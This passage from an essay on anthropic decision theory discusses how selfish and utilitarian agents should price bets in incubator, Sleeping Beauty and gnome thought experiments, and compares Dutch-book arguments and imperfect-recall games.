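At 60 cents, she would have committed herself to buying, but when the offer comes she refuses it.

Armstrong explains this by saying that the news changes what she wants as well as what she knows. Before the news, her utility on tails is the average of what the people in the two rooms would get, and afterwards it is only what the person in Room 1 gets.

We can confirm this with a buyer who follows SSA and revises her beliefs in the ordinary way. For her, hearing "Room 1" is like Beauty's learning that it is Monday, and it raises her probability for heads from 1/2 to 2/3. She therefore pays up to 2/3 for a ticket that pays on heads, exactly as she would have planned. The table gives each buyer's highest price for this ticket.

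| Buyer | Before she knows her room | Planned in advance for Room 1 | After she hears "Room 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, follows SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish, follows SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Armstrong's selfish agent | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Armstrong's agent acts as if she followed SSA until she learns her room, and as if she followed SIA afterwards. Her probabilities do not cause this reversal, because an agent who follows either rule throughout also sticks to her plan.

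A participant in the discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* described a similar change in a case where heads is equally likely to fill either cell and the ticket pays on tails. The selfish buyer who averages pays 1/2 while she doesn't know her cell. If she learns she is in cell B, she cares only about the money there, and her price rises to 2/3. The participant found this strange, because the cell makes no difference to the payoffs, and blamed SSA. But the price rises because the buyer has stopped averaging. Someone who follows SSA would still pay 1/2, since she was as likely to be in cell B on heads as on tails.

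She would also pay 2/3 if she learned that she was in the other cell, so a trader can predict that her price will rise. He buys a tails ticket from her for 55 cents before she learns her cell and sells it back to her for 60 cents afterwards. Unless she anticipates this, she loses five cents whichever cell she is in and however the coin landed.

Armstrong accepted that selfish agents have trouble with commitments of this kind, and he explored it in a story about Adam and Eve adapted from Bostrom. The couple have an even chance of producing trillions of trillions of descendants. One coupon pays them £1 if they have no descendants, and another pays £1 if they do. If Adam is selfish and has always known who he is, he values the coupons equally. But suppose everyone begins life as a rational baby who knows all about the possible worlds but not who he is. In the crowded world, such a baby is almost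 certainly not Adam or Eve, so he values the first coupon at about 5 × 10²³ times the second. If he can bind himself, he will still trade at that rate after learning that he is Adam.

Armstrong thought that agents should keep such commitments if other people could profit from their inconsistency, but he did not think this was obvious when nobody could. He also considered people who were never rational babies but act as if they had been. He compared this to Rawls's veil of ignorance and suggested that it would help selfish people agree on how to divide goods without threats or bargaining. That would be a reason for a group to adopt the rule, but it does not show that the woman in Room 1 would be irrational to refuse at 60 cents.

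### A hundred people and a coin

Dai thought the same method would go wrong even in a case without copies or memory loss. Suppose we take 100 people off the street and toss a fair coin. We tell 99 of them how it landed and tell the other the opposite. You are one of the 100, you are selfish, and you hear "heads". Most people would say a ticket paying $1 on heads is worth up to 99 cents to you.

Dai read Armstrong's argument as implying that a selfish agent should pay only 50 cents. On this reading, the agent decides like an average utilitarian who averages over the people who might be her, and she might be anyone who heard "heads". If the coin landed heads, there are 99 such people, who gain 1 − x on average. If it landed tails, there is one, who loses x. The two worlds are equally likely, so she breaks even when x is 1/2. An agent who reasoned like this would change her bets in response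 to evidence only if it ruled out a world completely. In an infinite universe, where everything that can happen happens somewhere, evidence would never rule out a world. Dai thought an approach more like AIXI's, which behaves more like SIA, would handle selfish preferences better.

Armstrong answered that the price should be 99 cents. If everyone who hears "heads" buys a ticket, 99 people gain 1 − x on heads and one person loses x on tails. An average utilitarian who considers all 100 people has an expected utility of

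½ · 1/100 · [99(1 − x) − x],

which is zero when x is 99/100. Dai replied that Armstrong had not averaged over everyone in the Room 1 case. If he had, the buyer would have paid 2/3 after hearing her room, not 1/2. Armstrong suggested that if we do average over only the people who heard "heads", we must also take into account that hearing it is much more likely when the coin really landed heads. He called this a preliminary thought, and the two of them continued the conversation in private.

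His suggestion gives the right price for the 100 people. Each has a 99 per cent chance of hearing "heads" if the coin landed heads and a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so the ticket is worth 99 cents. But if we treat Room 1 the same way, the buyer's price after the news is 2/3 and Armstrong's figure of 1/2 is wrong, because she was certain to hear "Room 1" on heads and had only an even chance of hearing it on tails.

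He could keep both answers by arguing that the cases differ. The people from the street existed before the toss, and each had some chance of hearing either result. A woman created in Room 1 might have nothing to identify her except her room, and the occupant of that room hears "Room 1" however the coin lands. On this view, 1/2 is the right price once she knows where she is. But she was already the occupant of a particular room before anyone told her which. If she thinks each room equally likely to have been hers and returns to the usual ticket, which pays on tails, her expected utility from buying is

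½[½(−x) + ½(1 − x)] + ½[½ · 0 + ½(1 − x)] = ½ − ¾x,

and she should pay up to 2/3 for it, even before she knows her room.

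## The argument that a selfish agent should pay two thirds

That last calculation assumes that the buyer belonged to a particular room before the coin landed, and that the room might have stayed empty. But she did not exist until the machine made her. In October 2014, Beluga's post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* introduced another person, who waits in the room to see whether anyone appears.

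### A gnome in each cell

Suppose each of two cells holds a gnome before the coin toss. The machine puts a human in each cell on tails but in only one on heads, and neither gnome knows whether that one would be his. The gnomes have no aims of their own, but a gnome who sees a human in his cell immediately adopts her aims.

Each gnome is certain to see a human if the coin lands tails and has an even chance of seeing one if it lands heads. When a human appears, his probability for tails therefore rises to

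(½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · ½) = 2/3.

If the human is selfish, the gnome now wants money only for her, so he advises her to pay up to 2/3 for the ticket. Beluga saw no reason for her to ignore him, since they want the same thing. The gnome needs neither SSA nor SIA, because he would have existed whichever way the coin landed. His observation was twice as likely on tails as on heads, and he updated his belief in the ordinary way.

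Beluga suspected that the argument had a flaw, since Armstrong had thought about these cases more carefully. The same gnome gives bad advice to people who are not selfish.

### Counting the second person twice

Suppose that the human is a total utilitarian. The gnome adopts her goal and keeps his probability of 2/3 for tails. He also reasons that on tails the other gnome will give the same advice, so two people will profit from it. He calculates

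⅓(−x) + ⅔ · 2(1 − x) = 0, so x = 4/5.

By the same method, an average utilitarian should pay up to 2/3. This price and the method's price for a total utilitarian are both too high. Calculated from the coin's probabilities alone, the total utilitarian's price is 2/3 and the average utilitarian's is 1/2.

We can see the mistake by setting the price at 75 cents. If everyone buys, they lose 75 cents on heads and gain 50 cents between them on tails, an average loss of 12.5 cents. So before the toss, a gnome who shared the total utilitarian's goal would advise against buying. After seeing a human, the same gnome would expect a gain of about 8 cents and recommend buying.

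He counted the second person twice. Her existence on tails made him more likely to see a human, which raised his probability for tails, and then he added her profit too. Beluga compared this to the reasoning that leads Psy-Kosh's deciders to say "yea".

The same mistake can occur without gnomes or newly created people. In another of Beluga's examples, a thousand total utilitarians who all reason alike wait in separate rooms. An organizer tosses a coin and offers the tails ticket to one of them if it lands heads and to two if it lands tails. Anyone who receives an offer should raise her probability for tails to 2/3. But if she also adds the other buyer's profit on tails, she will pay up to 4/5, even though all thousand would have agreed beforehand to pay at most 2/3.

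Armstrong agreed that she was double counting. His earlier work corrected for this with "divided responsibility", under which each buyer takes credit for only her share of a joint result. If she counts half of the two buyers' profit on tails, her price falls back to 2/3. In *All of lackofcheese's Comments + Replies*, the forum user lackofcheese objected that a decision theory is meant to achieve one's goals, not to apportion blame. Armstrong no longer relied on divided responsibility either. He preferred updateless reasoning, which also covers people who will make the same decision even though they can tell themselves apart.

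A selfish buyer does not need this correction because she never counts the other person's profit, so the gnome's advice could be right for her and wrong for the utilitarians. But a utilitarian can also say that the gnome wants what she wants, so we still need to explain why a utilitarian should not trust him.

### Money in cell B

The explanation depends on what the gnome wants if his cell stays empty. A gnome who acquires a goal only when he sees a human does not then care what happens to the person in the other cell, but a total utilitarian gnome does. lackofcheese therefore described a "pre-emptively submissive" gnome, who adopts the goal that a human in his cell would have, even if no human appears.

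To compare the two gnomes, call one gnome's cell B and the other cell C. Let $B and $C be the money that the people in those cells win or lose, with zero for an empty cell. The total utilitarian's utility is $B + $C. For a selfish person in cell B, lackofcheese proposed a utility of $B.

We also need an *indexical* total utilitarian, who cares about everyone's money but only in worlds where she exists. If she is the person who may appear in cell B, her utility is $B + $C when that cell is occupied and zero when it is empty. We can define an indexical average utilitarian in the same way. The table gives everyone's utility if all the humans who exist buy at price x.

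| Utility function | Heads, human in B (¼) | Heads, B empty (¼) | Tails (½) | Expected utility | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | −x | −x | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 3x/2 | 2/3 |
| Indexical total utilitarian | −x | 0 | 2(1 − x) | 1 − 5x/4 | 4/5 |
| Average utilitarian | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| Indexical average utilitarian | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 2/3 |

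The price of 4/5 is correct for the indexical total utilitarian. Beluga's original gnome gives every total utilitarian the advice that suits this unusual kind, because he too stops caring when his cell is empty. Selfishness has no separate indexical version, because $B is already zero if cell B is empty. The original gnome and the pre-emptive one therefore give the selfish person the same advice.

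On this view, the table also shows why Armstrong's comparison between a selfish person and an average utilitarian is wrong. They have the same utility in every world where the selfish person exists, but the average utilitarian still minds the loss on heads when cell B is empty. The selfish person matches only the indexical average utilitarian. Beluga had put this by saying that the gnome cares about the average welfare of the three people who might appear in his cell, one on heads and two on tails, all equally likely.

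The selfish person pays the same as the ordinary total utilitarian because the two cells are alike before the toss. The total utilitarian values $B + $C, and each cell contributes half of her expected utility. A selfish person's expected utility is therefore half of the total utilitarian's at any price, so both reach zero at the same price.

A total utilitarian who knows that cell B has someone in it might wonder why the empty cell should matter, since everyone's buying at 75 cents has a positive expected value given that knowledge. lackofcheese replied that she should consider every possible world that her decision affects, including those she has ruled out. If she ignores those worlds, she allows other people to ignore them too, and they will say "yea" in Psy-Kosh's game when she would rather they didn't. Ignoring them is usually harmless, but here the person alone in cell C would see exactly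 what the person in cell B sees, so the two must make the same choice.

This reply will not persuade someone who, like DiGiovanni, gives no weight to a world that does not exist. But the selfish buyer's price does not depend on the reply. If she rules out the case where cell B is empty and rescales the probabilities of the other two cases, her expected utility becomes 2/3 − x, and she still pays 2/3. An updateless agent with the utility function $B and an agent who revises her beliefs will pay the same price.

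### When to trust the gnome

Armstrong tested the argument by changing the gnomes, beginning with a version that supported Beluga. Each gnome wants money for whoever appears in his cell or, if nobody does, for somebody unconnected with the experiment, so he would advise paying 2/3. But Armstrong distrusted the gnome who never sees a human, so on heads he replaced that gnome with a second person whose deals are all void. Average utilitarians would then pay 2/3 instead of 1/2, because on heads they would divide the one buyer's loss by two. Armstrong took this as a sign that adding the gnome also changes the problem. Beluga answered that an average utilitarian naturally cares how many people there are, but does not include gnomes in the average.

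Armstrong also varied the number of gnomes. If the machine creates a gnome only where it creates a human, every gnome sees a human, and by his method they would recommend 1/2. He also asked what would happen with 50 gnomes on heads and two on tails. Suppose a gnome thinks he is equally likely to be any of those present. On heads he would have only a 1 in 50 chance of seeing a human, so if he saw one he would put the probability of tails at 50/51. The advice therefore seems to depend on how many gnomes we imagine. Beluga replied that a gnome whose existence depends on the coin faces the same problem as the human and cannot help to solve it. The gnomes are useful only because the same ones exist whichever way the coin lands.

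Armstrong's other changes kept both gnomes in place but gave a gnome with an empty cell an interest in the human next door. In one version, the gnome adopts the goals of the nearest human. In another, he hates the other human and wants her to lose money. The three gnomes in the table all want money for a selfish human in their own cell.

| What he wants if his cell is empty | Expected utility if humans buy at x | Highest price he recommends |
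|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ¼(−x) + ¼ · 0 + ½(1 − x) | 2/3 |
| Gains for the human next door | ¼(−x) + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) | 1/2 |
| Losses for the human next door | ¼(−x) + ¼(x) + ½(1 − x) | 1 |

A human in the gnome's cell would share her goal with all three gnomes, yet they recommend different prices. Agreement in the worlds where she exists is therefore not enough. Beluga proposed that a selfish person should follow the advice a gnome would have committed to before the toss if the gnome's utility matches hers in worlds where she exists and is constant in worlds where she does not. The constant need not be zero, since it adds the same amount to buying and to refusing. A utilitarian's concern does not depend on her own existence, so the gnome's utility has to match hers in every world.

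These conditions exclude the gnome who adopts his neighbour's goals and the one who hates her. They also settled a dispute between lackofcheese and another participant, who had argued that a human should follow a gnome if they have the same options, payoffs and probabilities when they decide. That participant agreed that this was too simple after seeing the calculations for the ordinary and indexical total utilitarians.

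Armstrong then suggested dropping the gnomes. As he now understood the disagreement, he had matched the selfish person with the average utilitarian because their utilities agree in worlds where these people exist, while Beluga's side also considered worlds where they do not exist. He began to suspect that the problem was another version of the puzzle of personal identity.

That seems right, because the constant-utility condition assumes rather than establishes that a selfish person doesn't care what happens in a world where the only human is in the other cell. If she regards whoever exists if the coin lands heads as herself, the gnome who adopts the nearest human's goals represents her better, and his answer is 1/2.

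### Learning which cell she is in

The egoist who felt no connection to other possible occupants of his cell rejected the utility function $B for this reason. lackofcheese replied that once a selfish buyer hears that she is in cell B, she could be only one person in any world that contains her, so $B is the only utility function that makes sense. Her price is then 2/3. It was already 2/3 if she had been adding the winnings of the two people she might have been on tails, but it rises from 1/2 if she had been averaging them. lackofcheese's objection to SSA was based on this rise.

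The price rises to 2/3 for someone who averages and then uses the prior probabilities of the worlds, but someone who follows SSA would normally revise her beliefs differently. Before the news, she gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four positions: alone in B, alone in C, in B with a neighbour, and in C with a neighbour. Hearing "cell B" rules out both positions in C. The two that remain are equally likely, so her probability for tails and her price both stay at 1/2. The person whose price rises to 2/3 ignores that, on tails, she could just as easily have been in cell C.

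Wei Dai's question about Room 1 is similar, except that the single person on heads was always in Room 1, so hearing "Room 1" was evidence for heads. Here, someone who follows SSA is equally likely to hear "cell B" on heads and on tails. The table gives each buyer's highest price for the usual ticket, which pays on tails.

| Buyer | Before she knows | After "cell B", heads cell random | After "Room 1", heads room fixed |
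|---|---|---|---|
| Follows SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Follows SIA | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Averages and uses the coin's chances | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The objection does apply to SSA if the buyer also changes her reference class. If she counts only people in cell B as observers like herself, there is only one person she could be in each remaining world. The tails world is twice as likely as the heads world with someone in B, so her probability for tails is 2/3.

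lackofcheese used a related example to argue that SSA gives different answers depending on the order in which one takes in the same information. Two fair coins determine who exists. Two heads produce a person in each of three rooms, and each of the other results produces one person, in a different room each time. A sign tells everyone the number of a room she is not in. If a woman starts with all the possible people and then reads her sign, her probability for two heads is 1/4. If she first leaves out everyone in the room her sign excludes, three results remain, all equally likely, and her probability for two heads is 1/3. Armstrong accepted this as the familiar problem of choosing a reference class.

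In a later exchange, which renamed the people in the cells Jack and Roger, lackofcheese limited the objection to people who value their own happiness "averaged over all of the subjectively indistinguishable people" they might be. Such a person would plan to refuse a ticket at 55 cents, but would want to buy it whether he learned that he was Jack or Roger. Neither Jack nor Roger gains anything from the refusal, whereas in the counterfactual mugging, a person who keeps to his plan gives up money so that he would have gained if the coin had landed differently.

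Armstrong replied that this person combines two incompatible ways of valuing worlds. While he does not know his name, he counts the loss on heads in full, whether Jack or Roger would suffer it. Once he knows that he is Jack, he ignores the world in which Roger is alone. To make the earlier valuation fit the later ones, he should count the loss on heads at only half its value from the start, because he has an even chance of being the one who suffers it. His expected utility would then be

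½ · ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

and he would pay 2/3 before and after learning his name.

He could also avoid the inconsistency by continuing to count the loss on heads in full. Even after learning that he is Jack, he would then have to care about Roger's money in the world where only Roger exists. This would keep his price at 1/2, provided that Jack and Roger still make the same decision. The test therefore rules out averaging over one's possible selves and then ceasing to value one of them, but someone who values the same people throughout can consistently pay either price.

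### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The view that a selfish person should pay 2/3 leads to much stranger bets when the numbers are larger. In Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics favours neither. Physicists are about to test which is right when a philosopher tells them he already knows it is the larger universe, because SIA makes it a trillion trillion times as likely. Even if the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a trillion to one, he would consider the larger one a trillion times as likely.

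A selfish philosopher who takes the gnome's advice will bet at the same odds. Suppose that there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and N identical ones in the larger, where N is a trillion trillion. There are N cells with a gnome in each, and a given gnome has only a 1 in N chance of seeing a philosopher if the universe is small. If each philosopher can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the universe is large, the break-even price satisfies

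½ · (1/N)(−x) + ½(1 − x) = 0, so x = N/(N + 1).

The selfish philosopher should therefore pay almost a whole dollar, without any evidence from physics.

Beluga acknowledged this consequence in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* but did not think it a strong objection, and put off explaining why. The post also lists some problems for SSA, including the Doomsday Argument, according to which humanity will probably die out early because someone drawn at random from a very large number of humans would be unlikely to be among the first few. SIA cancels this effect by favouring worlds with more people, but Beluga added that SIA has doomsday conclusions of its own. These comparisons give a reason to tolerate the philosopher's bets if every alternative is worse, but they do not make the bets more plausible.

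Armstrong points out that the story requires many philosophers. If each universe contained exactly one, a randomly chosen possible observer would be far more likely to exist in the larger universe, but an observer there would be less likely to be the philosopher by the same factor. These effects would cancel, so he should bet at even odds. But they cancel only if the philosopher has no more doubles in the larger universe than in the smaller. If people exactly like him occur at a constant rate among observers, a universe with a trillion trillion times as many observers should contain a trillion trillion times as many of them.

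Armstrong accepts that a total utilitarian would bet on the large universe at the extreme odds. If the universe is large, all N philosophers make the same bet and win. At odds of N to one, each gains only 1/N of what the single philosopher would lose in the small universe, but together they gain as much as he would lose. A total utilitarian can therefore accept these odds while thinking both universes equally likely. Armstrong considers this no more counter-intuitive than maximizing expected utility in other cases with large utilities and very small probabilities.

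A selfish philosopher cannot defend the bet like this, because he collects only his own winnings. Armstrong concludes that he should bet at even odds. But that also depends on how he weighs the loss in the small universe, where the only philosopher might be someone else. He should bet at even odds if he counts that philosopher as himself, as the agents Armstrong calls "psychologically" selfish do. Armstrong also describes "physically" selfish agents, who value only one particular individual, and accepts that they should pay 2/3 in the incubator. By the same reasoning, a physically selfish philosopher should bet at odds of N to one.

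The gnome is not presumptuous to make this bet, because his cell would almost certainly have stayed empty in the smaller universe, so the arrival of a philosopher is overwhelming evidence for the larger one. The philosopher can be equally confident only if he too was one of N candidates for existence, nearly all of whom would never have existed if the universe were small. Someone who finds that description absurd when N is a trillion trillion should also be wary of it in the incubator, where N is two.

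## Betting arguments that assume the waking selves share their winnings

Both prices for the ticket depend on how a selfish person values worlds in which someone else occupies her place. But if a bookmaker could take money, however the coin landed, from anyone who would pay only one half, she would have a practical reason to pay two thirds instead, regardless of how she values those worlds.

### Hitchcock's bets

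In *Beauty and the Bets*, Hitchcock (2004) used a Dutch book to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. As Conitzer (2015) describes it in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, the bookmaker sells her a ticket on Sunday for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking he sells her another ticket for $10 that pays $20 if the coin landed heads. If her credence in heads is still 1/2 when she wakes, all the tickets look fair to her, and a small discount would make her want them.

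| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −$10 |
| **Total** | **−$5** | **−$5** |

Hitchcock requires that the bookmaker know nothing that Beauty does not. He goes to sleep when she does, loses his memory as she does, and makes the same offer whenever they wake. Without this condition, a bookmaker could also trap someone whose credence in heads falls to 1/3. He would sell her a $15 ticket on Sunday that pays $30 on heads, and a $20 ticket on Monday that pays $30 on tails, and she would lose $5 either way. But if she knows that he makes the second offer only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If he repeats the offer on Tuesday, she gains $5 on tails.

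### One purse or several

The total in the table combines bets that Beauty makes on different days, which is natural if the money goes into her bank account and she goes home on Wednesday. The woman who goes home is $5 poorer however the coin landed, and if Beauty cares about her throughout the experiment, she has a selfish reason to avoid these bets.

Suppose instead that Beauty settles each bet in pleasure or pain that ends before she falls asleep, and that each self cares only about her own. Sunday's Beauty has an even chance of gaining or losing 15 units, and Monday's has an even chance of gaining or losing 10. Tuesday's Beauty always loses 10, because she wakes only on tails, but she doesn't know that it is Tuesday and so thinks she may win. The combined total is certain to be negative, but no self cares about that total or knowingly accepts a certain loss of her own.

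A Beauty who cares about both wakings may still not add up their results. The Beauty who values only the chocolate she will remember averages them. If she counts Sunday's bet in full and averages the results of her wakings, she loses 5 on heads and gains 5 on tails from Hitchcock's bets, which is a fair gamble. The tickets that did not guarantee a loss for someone with a credence of 1/3 now do, provided that the bookmaker offers the second ticket at every waking.

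| Tickets | Heads | Tails, adding the wakings | Tails, averaging the wakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's, for someone who gives heads 1/2 | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| The reverse, for someone who gives heads 1/3 | −5 | +5 | −5 |

Armstrong objects that Dutch books of this kind rely on implicit assumptions about how much each copy values the others. His principle of consistency over time lets Beauty on Sunday commit her later selves, so that they act like one person, but he says we must also know how they value one another.

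The argument cannot begin in the incubator, because nobody exists on Sunday to buy the first ticket. The people the machine creates all receive the same offers, so any set of bets that loses money in total on both heads and tails also loses money for each buyer on both. A buyer with coherent credences will refuse such a set, so a bookmaker cannot use these offers to rule out either 1/2 or 2/3.

*Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty* (2008) contains a Dutch book that a selfish Beauty would find harder to dismiss, though Draper and Pust had their own doubts about Hitchcock's argument. In their version, someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before offering her the second bet. If she follows SSA, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, so she would accept, for example, a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Together, this bet and Hitchcock's Sunday bet cost her $5 whether the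 coin lands heads or tails.

On Monday she still remembers Sunday, so if she ignores only bets from days the drug made her forget, she has to count both bets. But Conitzer points out that this Dutch book fails against "double halfers", who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday. It therefore does not show that 1/2 is the wrong price for a bet on heads before she learns what day it is.

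### Causal and evidential bettors

Even a Beauty who adds everything up may escape Hitchcock's bets. On tails her choices at the two wakings are linked. A causal decision theorist ignores this, since accepting a bet today does not cause her to accept one on the other day. An evidential decision theorist treats her acceptance today as a sign that she accepts on both days, so on tails she expects to lose $20. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, she values Hitchcock's waking bet at

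½ · $10 + ½ · (−$20) = −$5,

and refuses it.

Briggs generalized this result in 2010. A *halfer* is someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking, and a *thirder* is someone who gives it 1/3. Assuming that Beauty has the same information at every waking, Briggs proved that no Dutch book works against a thirder who follows causal decision theory or a halfer who follows evidential decision theory.

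The other two combinations are vulnerable. Hitchcock's bets work against the causal halfer, and Briggs devised another set for the evidential thirder. In Briggs's set, Beauty takes a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking she takes another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She ends up $5 poorer whichever way the coin lands. The table gives the value that each Beauty places on the two waking bets. Where that value is zero, a small bonus would make her accept.

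| Beauty | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet | Her price for the tails ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | $0 | −$7.50 | 1/2 |
| Causal thirder | −$3.33 | −$3.33 | 2/3 |
| Evidential halfer | −$5 | −$5 | 2/3 |
| Evidential thirder | −$10 | $0 | 4/5 |

To maximize her expected total winnings, Beauty has to give the tails world twice the weight in her decision, because she bets twice there. A thirder doubles its weight through her credence, while an evidential decision theorist doubles the amount at stake. A causal halfer therefore weights the two worlds equally, and an evidential thirder, who doubles both, gives tails four times the weight of heads. In general, if each bet pays X in world w and Beauty wakes N times there, she should accept when the sum of P(w) · N · X over all worlds is positive.

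The two safe Beauties pay 2/3, as the total utilitarian does. We should expect this, because Beauty loses money to a Dutch book when she fails to protect the sum of her winnings, and the total utilitarian wants the largest sum.

If a selfish Beauty values only her present bet, evidential decision theory does not change her price. Her acceptance is still evidence that her other self will lose $10, but she doesn't care about that loss. If she is a halfer, she values Hitchcock's waking bet at zero under both causal and evidential decision theory. The evidential halfer in the table refuses it only because she counts the other day's loss as her own.

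Philosophers disagree about what follows for Beauty's beliefs. In *When betting odds and credences come apart* (2006), Bradley and Leitgeb rejected Hitchcock's assumption that her credence should match the odds at which she finds a bet fair. Draper and Pust found this criticism unconvincing. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* also disagrees with it but argues that a halfer who loses to a bookmaker need not be irrational. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that a correct representation of the problem shows that the thirder satisfies the usual principles of rationality and explains why she avoids these losses. Briggs's second set of bets shows that a thirder who bets evidentially can still lose.

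*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem. A halfer who uses evidential decision theory instead avoids a guaranteed loss in the original experiment, but not in a variant by Conitzer.

### Conitzer's coloured rooms

In Conitzer's variant, Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and forgets Monday before she wakes on Tuesday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour from Monday's. Beauty sees the colour of her room but doesn't know the day.

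Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her another for $24 that pays $33 if that coin landed "opposite". If it landed "grey", she gains $22 on the first ticket and loses $24 on the second. If it landed "opposite", she loses $20 on the first and gains $9 at each of the two wakings. Either way, she loses $2 in total.

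Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three possibilities are then equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because each world that remains possible contains exactly one waking in a white room. The probability of "opposite" is therefore 2/3.

A causal decision theorist expects the $24 ticket to pay ⅔ · $33 = $22, so she refuses it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she buys in a white room, she also buys in a black one, since the two situations are symmetrical. She values buying at

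⅔ · $18 − ⅓ · $24 = $4,

and accepts. Before the experiment, however, she would have expected a policy of buying to lose $3, because "opposite" was then only as likely as "grey".

Beauty makes this mistake because, in the white room, she counts the worlds where buying in a black room makes money but not the only world where it loses money. She has ruled out that world, in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. Briggs's proof does not cover this case, because Beauty has different information in the two rooms.

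She could escape by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference. We could even suppose that a brain scan has shown Beauty that room colour does not influence her decisions.

A Beauty who cares only about her present bet avoids this loss by refusing the ticket, which she values at ⅔ · $9 − ⅓ · $24 = −$2 whichever decision theory she follows. The evidential Beauty loses money because she also counts her other self's winnings, although counting them protects an evidential halfer from Hitchcock's bets.

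Conitzer also removes the amnesia by replacing the two coloured-room wakings with two women, White and Black. Each woman wakes alone with probability 1/4, and both wake in separate rooms with probability 1/2. They bet from a joint account that both want to maximize. The bookmaker splits the first ticket equally between them, and they lose $2 in every case.

With separate accounts, the certain loss disappears. If White bought all her tickets, she would lose $13 when she woke alone and $1 when both women woke, but she would gain $11 when only Black woke. Conitzer has to specify the joint account because readers would not otherwise assume that two women share their money. When one woman wakes on two days, it is easy to assume without noticing that her waking selves share their winnings.

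Conitzer is less certain that the women's joint loss shows irrationality than he is about a single person's loss. Two rational people can both lose out in a prisoner's dilemma, but they want different things, while White and Black want the same thing. Bovens and Rabinowicz constructed a Dutch book against a group of three rational players with randomly assigned black and white hats, and they relate it to the dispute over Beauty's bets.

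### Plans made in advance and choices made on the way

Game theorists study similar situations as games of imperfect recall. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), a player has perfect recall if he never forgets what he did or knew, and if past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for him. In a standard example of imperfect recall, a driver on a road with two identical exits reaches one and cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

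Suppose the first exit is worth 0 to the driver, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he has to choose the same action at each exit, his best plan is to drive on, since otherwise he will turn off at the first. But when he reaches an exit and thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, turning off seems to be worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. He now wants to abandon the plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected. Battigalli (1997), discussing earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein, notes this kind of inconsistency, in which the best advance plan can fail over time even when the player's preferences do not change.

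The driver can do better by randomizing. If he drives on at each exit with probability q, his expected payoff is

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²,

which is highest when q is 2/3. He can also endorse this plan on the road. He will certainly reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so if he weights them by how often he expects to be there, as a thirder would, he gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. A causal decision theorist treats his choice at the other exit as fixed by the plan. Turning off now is then worth ⅖ · 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth ⅗ · (⅓ · 4 + ⅔ · 1) + ⅖ · 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

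A general result explains this agreement. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues (2023) study two kinds of equilibrium, in which a player already in the game sees no reason to change what she does. One combines a general form of thirding with causal decision theory, and the other combines a general form of double halving with evidential decision theory. They build on work by Briggs and by Oesterheld and Conitzer. The best advance plan is always an equilibrium of both kinds, though an equilibrium need not be the best plan.

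Tewolde and colleagues assume that a player's choice in one state of information has no influence on her choices in others. Conitzer's evidential Beauty violates this assumption when she treats her choice in the white room as settling her choice in the black one. The result also depends on the player having a single payoff for the whole game. The driver at the first exit and the driver at the second both want the best result at the end of the road. If each cared only about his own comfort at his exit, the game would not have one payoff to maximize.

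*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) discusses whether to judge a change of action by its effect on expected utility as calculated before the game or by the gains from the player's current situation onwards. It prefers the first approach for AI systems and teams, since their choices should serve the overall goal. The second approach also has a technical problem, because judging an action from within a situation that the plan never reaches requires beliefs about an impossible event. These reasons help a team that already has an overall goal, but they do not tell selfish selves how to combine their separate goals.

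Causal decision theorists face the same question in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if he expects you to leave a smaller sum in an open one. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is already in them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a person who thinks she may be a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the closed box. If she is one, leaving the open box could cause him to put the million in the closed one. They prove that, under certain conditions, this reasoning can lead a causal decision theorist to follow the best advance policy. But a simulated person will never spend the million, so she has a reason to leave the open box only if she cares about the person who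 will.

### What a price reveals

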